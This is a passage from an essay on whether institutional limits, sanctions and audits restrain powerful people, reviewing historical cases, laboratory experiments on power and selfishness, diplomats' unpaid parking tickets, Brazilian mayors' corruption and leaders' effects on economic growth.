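Later research has weakened the evidence from interest rates. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars, and that they moved with Dutch rates. Britain also didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. *Questioning Credible Commitment* argues that Britain needed several other commitment mechanisms besides Parliament's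 backing to convince lenders.

Other critics think that the important reforms came gradually, during the Civil War and after the restoration of the monarchy in 1660. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that Parliament's power over the king's income did change abruptly. He calculates that the grants it could let expire were worth about 7% of James II's annual income but 69% of William and Mary's. Parliament then became much more willing to approve taxes. Receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and were three times as high by 1700.

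The growth of the debt is stronger evidence than the fall in interest rates, because lenders advanced far more money during a war, when kings had often defaulted. But the Crown's larger tax income may have reassured them as much as the limits on its power did, and a single country's history can't separate the two effects. The case also shows only that the limits helped the Crown get what it wanted. Whether they did good overall depends partly on whether the war with France did, which a consequentialist would have to judge separately.

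### Leaders who accept limits

Parliament redesigned the government at the same time as it gave William the crown, so he didn't accept limits from a position of strength. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that dictators, too, are likely to accept limits when they come to power weak. A weak leader can promise to share the benefits of office with his rivals, but they know that he may break the promise once he is stronger. So he gives them positions in the state, which would help them overthrow him if he did. In her model, he does this even if he expects to become much stronger, because he has to survive until then. Rules restrain him only if they give his rivals this kind of power.

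Meng tested this theory with data on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 onwards, including their term limits, rules of succession and sharing of cabinet posts. She judged a leader's initial strength by how he came to power. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, she reports that leaders who started out strong were less likely to create these limits on their power. Among leaders who started out weak, those who created them were less likely to face coup attempts and stayed in office longer. The limits may have protected them, but leaders who could negotiate such limits may also have been more skilful politicians.

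Meng's finding fits Myerson's model better than it first appears to. In Myerson's example, a leader about to fight a rival with 30 captains wants 30 of his own, but after winning he would rather pay only about 23. He values being trustworthy most when he needs help. The most powerful agents therefore have the weakest selfish reason to bind themselves, though their mistakes may most need correcting.

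Even if an impartial leader no longer needs anyone's support, she has another reason to accept limits, because they may catch her mistakes. But she can't be sure she will still think so after years in power, so it would be safer to set those limits while she still depends on people who can insist on them.

### Where the need for trust runs out

An agent who is about to leave the game has little future cooperation to lose. Suppose, with the same figures as before, that she has one partner who is certain to find out if she cheats. She would cheat when only ten periods remained, because the remaining cooperation would be worth slightly less than 60. If the partner can foresee this, he will stop cooperating before then. That gives her a reason to cheat even earlier, and cooperation may unravel from the end back to the beginning.

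This problem is less serious for an impartial agent, because she cares about what happens after she leaves. If the foundation head is about to retire, a broken promise could still make it harder for her successor to work with governments. Even selfish leaders may care about their reputations, and Posner and Vermeule point out that many presidents worry about how they will be remembered. But if the foundation is about to spend its last money and close, she will have no successor whom a broken promise could harm.

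A large enough prize can also outweigh the value of trust, as Hobbes's Foole hoped a kingdom would. If the agent were confident of gaining 100 by cheating, she would cheat even if she were certain to lose cooperation worth 90. If the prize also meant that she no longer needed partners, losing their cooperation wouldn't harm her. Myerson rules out this possibility by assuming that every regime eventually faces a challenge for which it needs willing supporters. Rulers who think they have escaped this need may be mistaken, but if they are 90% sure, their expected loss from cheating is only 9.

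As with Hobbes's reply to the Foole, an agent's need to be trusted protects victims only if the agent depends on them or on people who care about them. Myerson notes that a leader can keep his court's support while cheating people whom his courtiers regard as aliens. The English Parliament protected lenders because it represented people with property, but this did not similarly protect the poor.

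Myerson suggests that if a leader regularly proclaims his obedience to a constitution while he is winning supporters, they may take a later violation as a sign that he will cheat them too. Similarly, the foundation head could announce to all her partners that she will honour every funding promise for its full term. If she then abandoned the small country, her other partners would have reason to worry about their own agreements. But she would include the small country in this announcement only if she already cared about it.

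## Laboratory experiments on power, moral conduct and judgement

Models of rulers and their supporters usually treat a leader's character and judgement as fixed. Acton thought power made both worse, but his examples could not show whether power had corrupted the rulers or ruthless people were good at gaining it. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning power at random. If the people who receive it then behave worse than those who don't, their earlier characters are unlikely to explain the difference.

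### Leaders who set their own pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with business students at a Swiss university. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the others have to accept the division. In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly picked 162 of the 478 students as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and chose once from a menu of three or four options. The researchers counted leaders with more followers or more options as more powerful. A separate group of 90 students, who read descriptions of similar games, also thought such leaders had more power.

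The table shows the payoffs in points, which the researchers exchanged for cash. Only leaders with the longer menu could choose the last option. Leaders did not see the words "prosocial" and "antisocial".

| Option | Leader gets | Single follower gets | Total | Each of three followers gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 410 | 190 | 790 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 420 | 210 | 840 |
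| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 400 | 170 | 780 |
| Very antisocial | 370 | 10 | 380 | 130 | 760 |

The two antisocial options gave the leader 5 points more than the default for every 6 points her followers lost, so an impartial leader had no reason to choose them. Leaders with one follower and the shorter menu had an estimated 39% chance of making an antisocial choice. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with the longer menu and 78% with both.

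Everyone played anonymously, and followers could do nothing about a leader's choice, so the leaders were all equally unaccountable and differed only in their power. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of power fairly well, but it can't show how much of the selfishness came from impunity.

Having more followers also changed how the harm was spread. The antisocial option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues accept that leaders may have thought, correctly, that they were doing less harm to each person. They compare this with leaders who raid public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little. A consequentialist has to add up the followers' losses, which total 60 points in both cases, and also count the good the leader could have done instead. Compared with the prosocial option, the antisocial one left the group 20 points worse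 off when there was one follower and 60 points worse off when there were three.

The longer menu gave leaders more discretion, but it also raised the most they could gain over the default from 50 points to 150. The extra selfishness may therefore show only that larger rewards tempt more people.

The second experiment followed leaders over time, using data from 240 students, 168 of whom acted as leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one, and the researchers announced these results before the game. Leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen group of 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third,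 while nothing changed for the other 96.

Many leaders broke a standard they had just endorsed. Of the 94 leaders with constant power who had not called the antisocial option responsible, 50 chose it at least once in the last two stages, as did 54 of the 67 equivalent leaders who gained power. The estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% for leaders who gained power, but stayed between 13% and 15% for those with constant power. The biggest rise came when the researchers added the most profitable option, so temptation may again explain much of it.

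Several weeks before the game, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that measured honesty, among other traits. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less afterwards. With 168 leaders, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Honest leaders may also continue to behave better than dishonest ones because they start out better. Still, these results give a board little reason to stop monitoring a chief executive because she is honest.

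The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva and found that power increased selfishness most in leaders with high levels. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of power itself, because it is a single result from a fairly small sample and the experiment did not change anyone's testosterone.

### Whether power changes moral reasoning

Power might make people selfish by changing how they think about right and wrong. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues tested this in *Does power corrupt the mind?* by repeating the first Swiss experiment with an extra step. They recruited 445 business students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The leaders first learned how many followers and options they had. Before choosing, they answered questions about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain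 an overdose of painkillers. They ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and scored higher if they favoured justice and the common good over self-interest, social approval or existing rules.

The table compares how often leaders made an antisocial or very antisocial choice in the two experiments. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are simple percentages.

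| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The longer menu made leaders more selfish in both experiments. Extra followers had a large effect on what leaders paid in Switzerland but no clear effect in the repeat, though they did lower leaders' moral reasoning scores by about 7 points, from an average of around 40. The longer menu had no clear effect on those scores.

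Giurge and colleagues found a small indirect effect, in which extra followers weakened leaders' moral reasoning and weaker moral reasoning made leaders slightly more selfish. But the effect came from an analysis they devised after their planned one did not fit the data, and they call the evidence suggestive. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at students who took part for course credit as well as money. Changes in moral reasoning therefore explain little of the selfishness in these games.

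A simpler explanation is that people take more when there is more to take. Which explanation is right matters to a powerful person deciding how far to trust her own moral judgement. If power has weakened her principles, she should be wary of her judgement even when she has nothing to gain, but if it has only exposed her to temptation, she has less reason for doubt in those cases. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict how powerful people will behave, because power usually brings more to take.

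### Strictness about rules

In 2009 the social psychologists Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel reported that power makes people more rule-minded. In one of their dilemmas, a doctor learns that a young man who feels well has an incurable disease that will kill him within months. Hospital rules require the doctor to tell him immediately, but the patient is about to go on a holiday he has always dreamed of. People who felt powerful were more inclined than people who felt powerless to say that the doctor should follow the rule rather than let the patient have his holiday first.

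According to Giurge and colleagues, Lammers and Stapel found that power had the opposite effect when the decision would benefit the powerful person, making people pay more attention to outcomes. If that is right, the foundation head would insist that the hospitals she funds keep to their contracts, but would weigh the consequences of keeping her own promise when it became inconvenient.

Two years after this paper appeared, investigators found that Stapel had been inventing data. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the three committees of inquiry, reports a final count of 55 fraudulent papers among the 137 publications they examined, and serious evidence of fraud in another 10. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), the committees concluded that the fraud came to light so late partly because science in the circles around Stapel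 had "failed" on a major scale.

Lammers published a list of his papers that he said were free of Stapel's fraudulent data. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared the list with Stapel's publications and found that it omitted only one of their joint papers, which was about power and income. Lammers therefore seems to have vouched for the paper on moral thinking. But this was his own assurance, not a finding of the inquiry, so that paper's result needs support from experiments that did not involve Stapel.

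Zheng and Guinote (2022) repeated the doctor experiment in *How power affects moral judgments*. They asked 139 students at a British university to imagine a day in the life of either a managing director or an ordinary employee. The students then rated what the doctor should do, from 1 (wait until after the holiday) to 9 (tell the patient immediately). Those who had imagined a director's day averaged 6.40, and those who had imagined an employee's day averaged 4.68.

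Some students also had to memorise digits while they read the story, which left them less attention for the dilemma. The directors' average hardly changed, at 6.11, but the employees' rose to 6.03. Zheng and Guinote conclude that powerful people follow rules by intuition, while the powerless weigh the consequences if they have time to think. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in how memorising digits affected the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

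In a closer replication, published in 2024, researchers asked 99 people in Britain to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. On the same scale, those who recalled having power averaged 6.96 and the others 5.70. Power accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The researchers compare this with 27% in the original experiment, but when planning their sample they treated the same figure, 0.27, as a different measure of effect size, on which it would correspond to about 7% of the variation. The two results may therefore be closer than the comparison suggests.

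The same project surveyed 196 employees of a government department and three companies in China. They read about a father who takes confidential work home, against company rules, because he has an urgent deadline and nobody else can look after his child. Employees with subordinates were less likely to approve than employees without any, even after the researchers allowed for age and length of service. Power accounted for only about 2% of the variation in approval. The survey can't show that having subordinates caused the difference, since companies may promote people who respect rules.

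The researchers gave 145 people a version of the trolley problem, in which throwing a switch diverts a runaway train from five victims towards one. The victims were people in half of the stories and sculptures in the other half. Participants who had recalled being powerful were less willing to throw the switch than those who had recalled being powerless when the victims were sculptures, but the two groups gave similar answers when the victims were people. An experiment in which 214 students considered pushing a man or a sculpture off a footbridge produced a similar pattern.

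The gap closed mainly because powerless people became stricter when someone would die, while the powerful were about as reluctant to sacrifice a sculpture as a person. Each group had only about 36 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, but the results don't suggest that power makes people more willing to kill for the greater good. Zheng and Guinote report that a 2019 study by Lammers and others likewise found no effect of power on final choices in dilemmas of this kind. But that study also found that power increased deliberation, which conflicts with Zheng and Guinote's view that powerful people rely on intuition.

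Psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" if it breaks a rule for a better result in the story. A person can give this answer without caring equally about everyone, and a sophisticated consequentialist can reject it for indirect reasons. For example, participants who wanted the doctor to tell the truth may have been thinking about patients' trust in hospitals. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how strictly people apply rules, but much less about whether powerful people are better or worse at judging when to break them.

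### Confidence and advice

Whether a powerful agent may break rules depends partly on how reliable she is. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Fast and others, which found that power makes people overconfident. They also cite experiments in which powerful people tended to ignore advice and were worse at seeing things from other people's point of view.

Overconfidence makes an agent act on judgements that she should set aside, even though it does not make those judgements less accurate. Suppose the foundation head is right in 70% of the cases in which she favours breaking a promise, but believes she is right in 90%. On the earlier figures for a foundation head whose mistakes go uncorrected, she needs to be right about 75% of the time for breaking the promise to be worthwhile. She would expect to do 592 units of good by breaking it, but the true expected result is a loss of 208 units.

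A powerful person who ignores advice can also make less accurate decisions, because disagreement from someone with good judgement would have warned her that she might be wrong. But she loses little by ignoring advisers who only tell her what she wants to hear, and powerful people may have more such advisers. An experiment can't test for this if the advice comes from a stranger with no reason to flatter the participant.

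### Remembered power and its replication record

Many researchers study power by asking people to remember having it, rather than by giving them any, and assume that the memory puts them in the same state of mind. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, tested this method on Americans they recruited online. In their first experiment, 97 people wrote about an occasion when they had power or lacked it. Those who remembered having power then felt more confident on average. But the researchers only asked how confident, certain and self-assured people felt, and gave them no task on which they could be right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that remembering power makes people overconfident.

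Their next two experiments produced no significant average effect. In one, 146 people said how quickly they would move out if their landlord wanted the flat back. In the other, 100 people judged whether it would be acceptable to break the speed limit when they were late for an appointment. Lammers's earlier work with Stapel, which used the same speeding question, suggested that powerful people condemn in others what they excuse in themselves. That double standard disappeared, and even reversed, among people who recalled having power they thought they had not deserved.

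Lammers and colleagues argue that remembering having power affects people only if the memory comes easily, because people who struggle to think of an example may conclude that they aren't very powerful. In both experiments, remembering power made people more disobedient or more tolerant of speeding if they had found it easy. But the researchers measured how easy people found it instead of varying this themselves, and asked about it only after people had given their other answers. People who easily remember having power may have more of it in real life, or differ in other ways.

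A fourth experiment addressed this objection, though only for confidence. The researchers asked 202 people to recall either two or eight occasions when they had power or lacked it. Among those asked for two, the powerful group's average confidence was 5.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 for the powerless group. Among those asked for eight, the averages were 4.76 and 4.62. If thinking about power were enough to produce the gap in confidence, recalling eight occasions should have produced at least as large a gap as recalling two.

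Sturm and Antonakis warned in 2015 that people asked to recall an experience of power may guess what the experimenter wants and behave accordingly. Lammers and colleagues reply that the people who wrote down eight memories had the most opportunity to guess the purpose but showed the smallest effect. This is a reasonable answer for that experiment, although the longer task may also have tired or annoyed people. It doesn't rule out guessing in the usual experiments, which ask for only one memory.

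Other ways of making people feel powerful have also been hard to replicate. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported effects from standing in an expansive pose, but in 2015 Ranehill and others found no effect on hormones or risk-taking in a large sample. Lammers and colleagues point out that the second team had people hold the pose for three minutes instead of one, which may have felt awkward. That may explain the different results, but an effect that depends on how many minutes someone holds a pose would be a poor guide to the behaviour of people who hold office for years.

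The pay experiments are more convincing in this respect. Leaders really controlled other people's earnings, and the researchers did not tell the leaders that some had more power than others. But the effect of having more followers did not appear in the second laboratory, and the effect of having a more profitable option is better supported.

### Having to explain a decision

In a second experiment, Zheng and Guinote asked 137 students about a version of the footbridge dilemma involving sculptures. Tom is on a bridge with a sculpture that its owner has asked him to look after. A runaway train is about to destroy five other sculptures, and the only way to save them is to push this one onto the track. Some students first imagined being a managing director, while the others described their own typical day. Before the students read the story, the researchers told half of each group that they would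 have to explain their choice and should take their time.

The students rated how appropriate it would be to push the sculpture, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). These are their average ratings.

| Group | No explanation required | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined being a managing director | 3.74 | 5.18 |
| Described their own day | 4.85 | 4.71 |

Having to explain themselves made participants who imagined being directors more willing to sacrifice the sculpture, and had no clear effect on the others. The demand for reasons therefore weakened the directors' respect for a rule, although people who want powerful agents to answer for their decisions often hope it will strengthen it. A consequentialist might welcome the result, since five sculptures would survive and one would be destroyed. But breaking the promise to look after the sculpture also does some harm, and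 the story has too little detail to show which answer is better. The experiment therefore shows that expecting to give reasons can change powerful people's judgements, but not that it makes them more accurate.

The instruction also combined the need to explain with advice to think slowly, and either could have caused the change. The students faced no penalty for a bad explanation, so their situation was closer to scrutiny than to the threat of a sanction. Real leaders often face both, and their audience may have made its preferences clear. A minister who knows what a parliamentary committee wants to hear can prepare a defence that will please it without examining her decision any more carefully.

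Giurge and colleagues found a hint that anonymity matters. They had excluded a few leaders whose sessions were so small that people might have worked out who was who. When they included these leaders, the longer menu no longer had a statistically significant effect on selfishness. They suggest that leaders may act less selfishly when they can identify their followers. But the change in the result comes from adding about a dozen students, and losing significance is weak evidence that those students behaved differently.

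Bendahan and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which leaders know that they may be caught and will lose heavily if they are. That would measure how well sanctions deter selfishness. Experimenters could also measure the value of correction by giving other leaders an auditor who reverses harmful choices but never fines anyone. If the leaders who faced fines behaved better, this would show that punishment deters. If the audited leaders caused less harm without changing their behaviour, this would show that outsiders can protect people from a leader they can't deter.

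### Breaking rules for other people's benefit

Nearly all this evidence on conduct concerns selfishness. In the pay experiments, a leader who chose the worst option with a single follower gained 150 points and took 180 from the follower (€7.50 and €9 at the rate Giurge and colleagues used). The leader could see both amounts, so she didn't need to persuade herself that the group would benefit. The foundation head, by contrast, believes that breaking her promise will help millions of people, and the danger is that she is wrong.

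The experiments closest to her case are by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky. According to Giurge and colleagues, the three researchers found in 2015 that power made people more likely to act unethically, such as by lying, when this benefited themselves, but less likely when it benefited others. If that holds outside the laboratory, powerful people may be less tempted than the rest of us to break rules out of pure benevolence. But the experiments separated self-interest from benevolence, and the two are usually mixed in real cases. A vaccine programme, for example, would help strangers and also make its founder famous.

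Power's effects may also depend on an agent's existing goals. Giurge and colleagues cite research in which power strengthened concern for others among people who already tended to have it. On this view, power makes people more effective at pursuing whatever they already care about. That would be reassuring about a sincere altruist's motives, and it fits badly with Acton's view that power corrupts. But it wouldn't make her forecasts more accurate, and someone who pursues a mistaken plan more effectively does more harm. Giurge and colleagues also warn that some findings linking power to a sense of responsibility may reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted.

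Another experiment bears on Hume's claim that only compassion would restrain us from taking whatever we wanted from creatures too weak to resist. According to Giurge and colleagues, Handgraaf and others found in 2008 that power made people more selfish in dividing money, but that this effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. Some people may feel more responsible for someone who depends on them entirely. If so, a powerful agent may treat helpless people better than people who can resist a little. But compassion for one person in a laboratory may not extend to a distant population that a leader knows only from reports.

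The participants were mostly students, and nobody held power for long. The first pay experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and even in the longer one no leader earned more than $98. A head of government has years to get used to obedience, and may lose contact with people who would contradict her. But she also has experience, professional advisers and a reputation to protect, which a student leader lacks. Giurge and colleagues note that people in organisations may not always be conscious of their power, so its effects there could be weaker than in their experiment. A small effect on students therefore need not become a large one in a president.

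A better test of well-meant rule-breaking would give leaders a rule and incomplete evidence that breaking it would help the group, but no share of any gains. The experimenters would know which breaches helped, so they could count how often leaders were right when they broke the rule. They could also vary the number of people affected, the quality of the advice and the chance that someone would reverse a mistake.

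## What officials do when sanctions are removed or added

Real officials are harder to study than students in a laboratory, because researchers can't randomly exempt them from punishment. Researchers have instead studied how officials behave when a law adds or removes a sanction, for example by exempting one group from a penalty, barring a politician from running again, or sending auditors to towns chosen by lottery. Like the experiments, most of these cases involve private gain rather than well-meant rule-breaking.

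### Diplomats who could not be fined

Diplomats at the United Nations are immune from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States. Until late 2002, New York could ticket their cars but could not make them pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to see who broke the rules when they faced no penalty. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The average was about 17 a year per diplomat, but the number varied enormously by country.

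| Home country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Of the 149 missions, 22 averaged 0.0 unpaid tickets per diplomat before enforcement, including those of Britain, Canada and Sweden. Diplomats from two of these missions, Oman's and Turkey's, often parked illegally but paid their fines, and some very small missions may have managed with the two free spaces each mission received. But Japan had 47 diplomats in New York and Britain had 31, and hardly any of them left a ticket unpaid.

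Fisman and Miguel attribute much of the difference to norms that diplomats brought from home. Moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's on a survey-based corruption index was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. But the index is a rough guide, since its raw correlation with tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18, and Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good score.

In October 2002, the State Department let the city take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets then fell by more than 98%. Total tickets, paid and unpaid, also fell by well over 90%, so the drop did not come simply from diplomats paying their tickets. The change applied to every mission at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have caused such a large and sudden fall.

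Both sides of the dispute can use this study. Glaucon was sure that a just man with the ring would behave like an unjust one. The Norwegians did not behave that way, so some people evidently follow rules without the threat of punishment, although free parking is a smaller temptation than a kingdom. But the Egyptians and Bulgarians changed their conduct almost completely when they stood to lose their plates, which is hard to explain if immunity makes little difference.

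The main doubt about the well-behaved diplomats is whether they were beyond punishment, since they might have feared their own foreign ministries or newspapers. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 relevant stories, nearly all about the general problem. Diplomats who broke the rules early did not have shorter postings, and a former city commissioner recalled that missions rarely if ever punished anyone for parking violations. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence is not conclusive. They also found about half as many violations by diplomats from countries that received American economic aid. They suggest these diplomats felt goodwill towards their hosts, but some may have thought it unwise to annoy a donor.

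Diplomats also seem to have behaved worse the longer they stayed in New York. Unpaid tickets increased fastest, in proportional terms, among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel put the average increase at 8.4% a month. But their table lists the logarithm of months as the variable, which would mean an increase of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled. The difference between countries also lost statistical significance when they compared each diplomat only with himself over time. If the pattern is real, a leader's good conduct in her first year of impunity is weak evidence of how she will behave in her tenth.

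Diplomats could escape parking fines, but they were not powerful in the relevant sense, because even a car that blocks a fire hydrant usually does little harm. The study is therefore evidence about the effect of removing sanctions, not the effect of larger errors. It also cannot show how many diplomats had a good reason to park illegally. Tickets issued late at night and far from the United Nations, when work was an unlikely excuse, show a similar pattern, but they made up only about 4% of the total.

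### Mayors who could not stand again

Brazilian mayors control large budgets for schools, clinics and roads, and may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors risk losing the next election. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 towns to calculate how much of the audited money was lost to theft, rigged contracts or inflated bills.

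Towns with first-term mayors lost 5.5% of the money and towns with second-term mayors lost 7.4%, so towns whose mayors faced re-election lost about a quarter less. The audited towns were selected by lottery, but voters had decided which mayors got a second term, and they might have preferred a particular kind of politician. Ferraz and Finan therefore made several narrower comparisons.

| First-term mayors compared with second-term mayors | Reduction in the share of money lost, in percentage points |
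|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, without adjustment | 1.9 |
| All, adjusted for differences between mayors and towns | 2.7 |
| Towns where the previous mayor had run again, allowing for his margin of victory or defeat | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Only those who later won re-election, and so were good at politics | 4.0 |
| Only those who had been mayor in the past, and so had experience | 3.8 |

The third comparison accounts for differences between towns, because towns where the mayor barely won should resemble towns where he barely lost. Its estimates are imprecise, and the lowest could easily be due to chance. The last two comparisons make it less likely that second-term mayors stole more only because they were abler politicians or had learned how. First-term mayors also had more to lose from a bad report, so they might have bribed the auditors. But Ferraz and Finan found no sign that auditors were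 more lenient with them in an election year, or when they belonged to the president's or governor's party.

Removing one sanction mattered most where there were few others. Second-term mayors lost nearly 10 percentage points more than first-term mayors in towns with no local newspaper or radio station, compared with 1.4 points more in towns that had one. The gap was also small in towns where a judge sat. A founder who appoints her own trustees and works in places with few journalists is closer to a second-term mayor in a town without a radio station.

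However, towns with local media lost more money under first-term mayors than towns without. Ferraz and Finan suggest that a corrupt mayor who expects voters to find him out anyway may take what he can while in office. A sanction deters only people who think they can avoid it by behaving well.

The auditors also recorded mismanagement, such as storing medicine badly, serving expired school lunches, or spending health money on teachers' salaries or other public services. A mayor who moves health money to teachers' salaries breaks a rule, perhaps because he thinks the children need teachers more than the clinic needs equipment. First-term and second-term mayors committed about the same amount of mismanagement. Ferraz and Finan had expected this, since voters rarely notice such breaches or care about them.

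This null result is more relevant to the foundation head's case than the findings about theft are. It suggests that the threat of losing office does little to prevent carelessness or well-meant but unauthorised acts. But Ferraz and Finan counted well-meant breaches together with careless ones, and nobody checked whether the diverted money did more good where it ended up.

Elections may also have made mayors work harder. By election year, first-term mayors were about 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to win a federal grant for a public work such as a road or clinic. Voters can easily see such projects, so the difference may partly reflect a wish for popularity. An official whom nobody can remove has less reason to please voters, which is an advantage when voters are wrong.

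### What audits changed

An audit can lead both voters and prosecutors to punish a mayor. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006), an earlier paper on the same programme, found that audits before an election reduced incumbents' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there were radio stations. This effect measures how voters punished past conduct. To see whether audits changed later conduct, researchers needed towns that the lottery had picked more than once.

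Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns in later audit rounds that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Towns were assigned to these groups at random. Those audited before had about 8% fewer corrupt acts. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%, though that was only about half a percentage point.

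An earlier audit did not make another one more likely, so a mayor who knew the true risk would have had little reason to change his behaviour after being audited. Avis and colleagues think that mayors did not know the risk and learned from experience. The effect of audits in neighbouring towns supports this. Each neighbouring audit was associated with about 7.5% less corruption in towns with an AM radio station, and had no clear effect in towns where the news was less likely to arrive. An agent's belief that she can act with impunity can therefore matter as much as whether she actually can. Someone who has never been investigated may hold that belief too strongly.

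Mayors seem to have feared courts more than voters. Avis and colleagues modeled how mayors and voters respond to audits and attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to the legal consequences mayors expected. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but a simpler comparison also suggests that elections mattered less. Second-term mayors, who had no election to fear, responded about as strongly as first-term mayors, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

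Avis and colleagues found neither of two patterns that would suggest mayors had learned to hide corruption instead of reducing it. They did not find that auditors detected less corruption when they returned to the same kinds of spending, or that mayors moved money to areas where theft is harder to detect. However, they could not completely rule out better concealment.

These audits corrected little harm directly, because the auditors usually arrived after the mayor had spent the money. They served mainly as a threat, which had no detectable effect on mismanagement.

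Other field studies summarised by Avis and colleagues suggest that the size and duration of the effect depend on how the audits work. In an experiment with Indonesian road projects, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. When villages knew that auditors would come, this fell by 8 percentage points, which still left a good deal of money missing. In Brazil, the government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them within a year, and the share of contracts involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. But in Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. A leader who accepts one review early in her career has therefore not solved the problem permanently.

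### Whether unconstrained leaders do more harm or only vary more

Economic growth is a better measure than theft of the errors that powerful agents make in good faith, since a leader can damage growth with a sincere but foolish policy. But comparing the average growth of dictatorships and democracies would not test whether power magnifies error, because power also magnifies success, and successes can offset errors in an average.

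Suppose half of all leaders have good ideas, which would raise annual growth by 2 percentage points, and half have bad ideas, which would lower it by 2. Institutions can restrain leaders in different ways.

| Constraint on the leader | Good leader's effect | Bad leader's effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Halves everything the leader does | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Halves only the harm from bad ideas | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |

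The first two rows have the same average, but results vary twice as much without constraints. So if a lack of constraints only gives leaders more influence, researchers should find greater variance but the same average. Unconstrained leaders do worse on average only if institutions can tell bad ideas from good ones, as in the last row, or if power makes leaders worse, as Acton believed.

It is hard to isolate leaders' effect on growth because growth also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. If leaders had no influence, growth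 should change no more after these deaths than at other times. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* reports that their data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries, including 65 who died in office of natural causes and 12 who died in office in accidents.

Growth did change, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Jones and Olken found the strongest effects in autocracies where leaders faced fewer constraints, which fits both the argument from magnified error and Sah's contrast between Lee Kuan Yew and Idi Amin. But an autocrat's death may also start a struggle over the succession, which could disrupt growth regardless of his policies. The sample also included only 22 democratic leaders, so the lack of a clear effect among them may be due to chance.

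Unconstrained leaders may be worse on average as well as more variable. In a 2004 draft, Jones and Olken reported that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died. That claim is missing from the abstract of the published paper, so it deserves little weight.

Easterly and Pennings later challenged the link with autocracy in *Leader Value Added* (2020). They estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that leaders outside democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect. Many of the leaders who did have one were surprises, which is a reason not to draw lessons from famous leaders. The result weakens the case for magnified error but does not refute it. An effect is significant only if it is large compared with the usual fluctuations in growth. If growth in autocracies is more erratic for other reasons, such as dependence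 on oil, autocrats could have larger effects and still be no more likely to have statistically significant ones.

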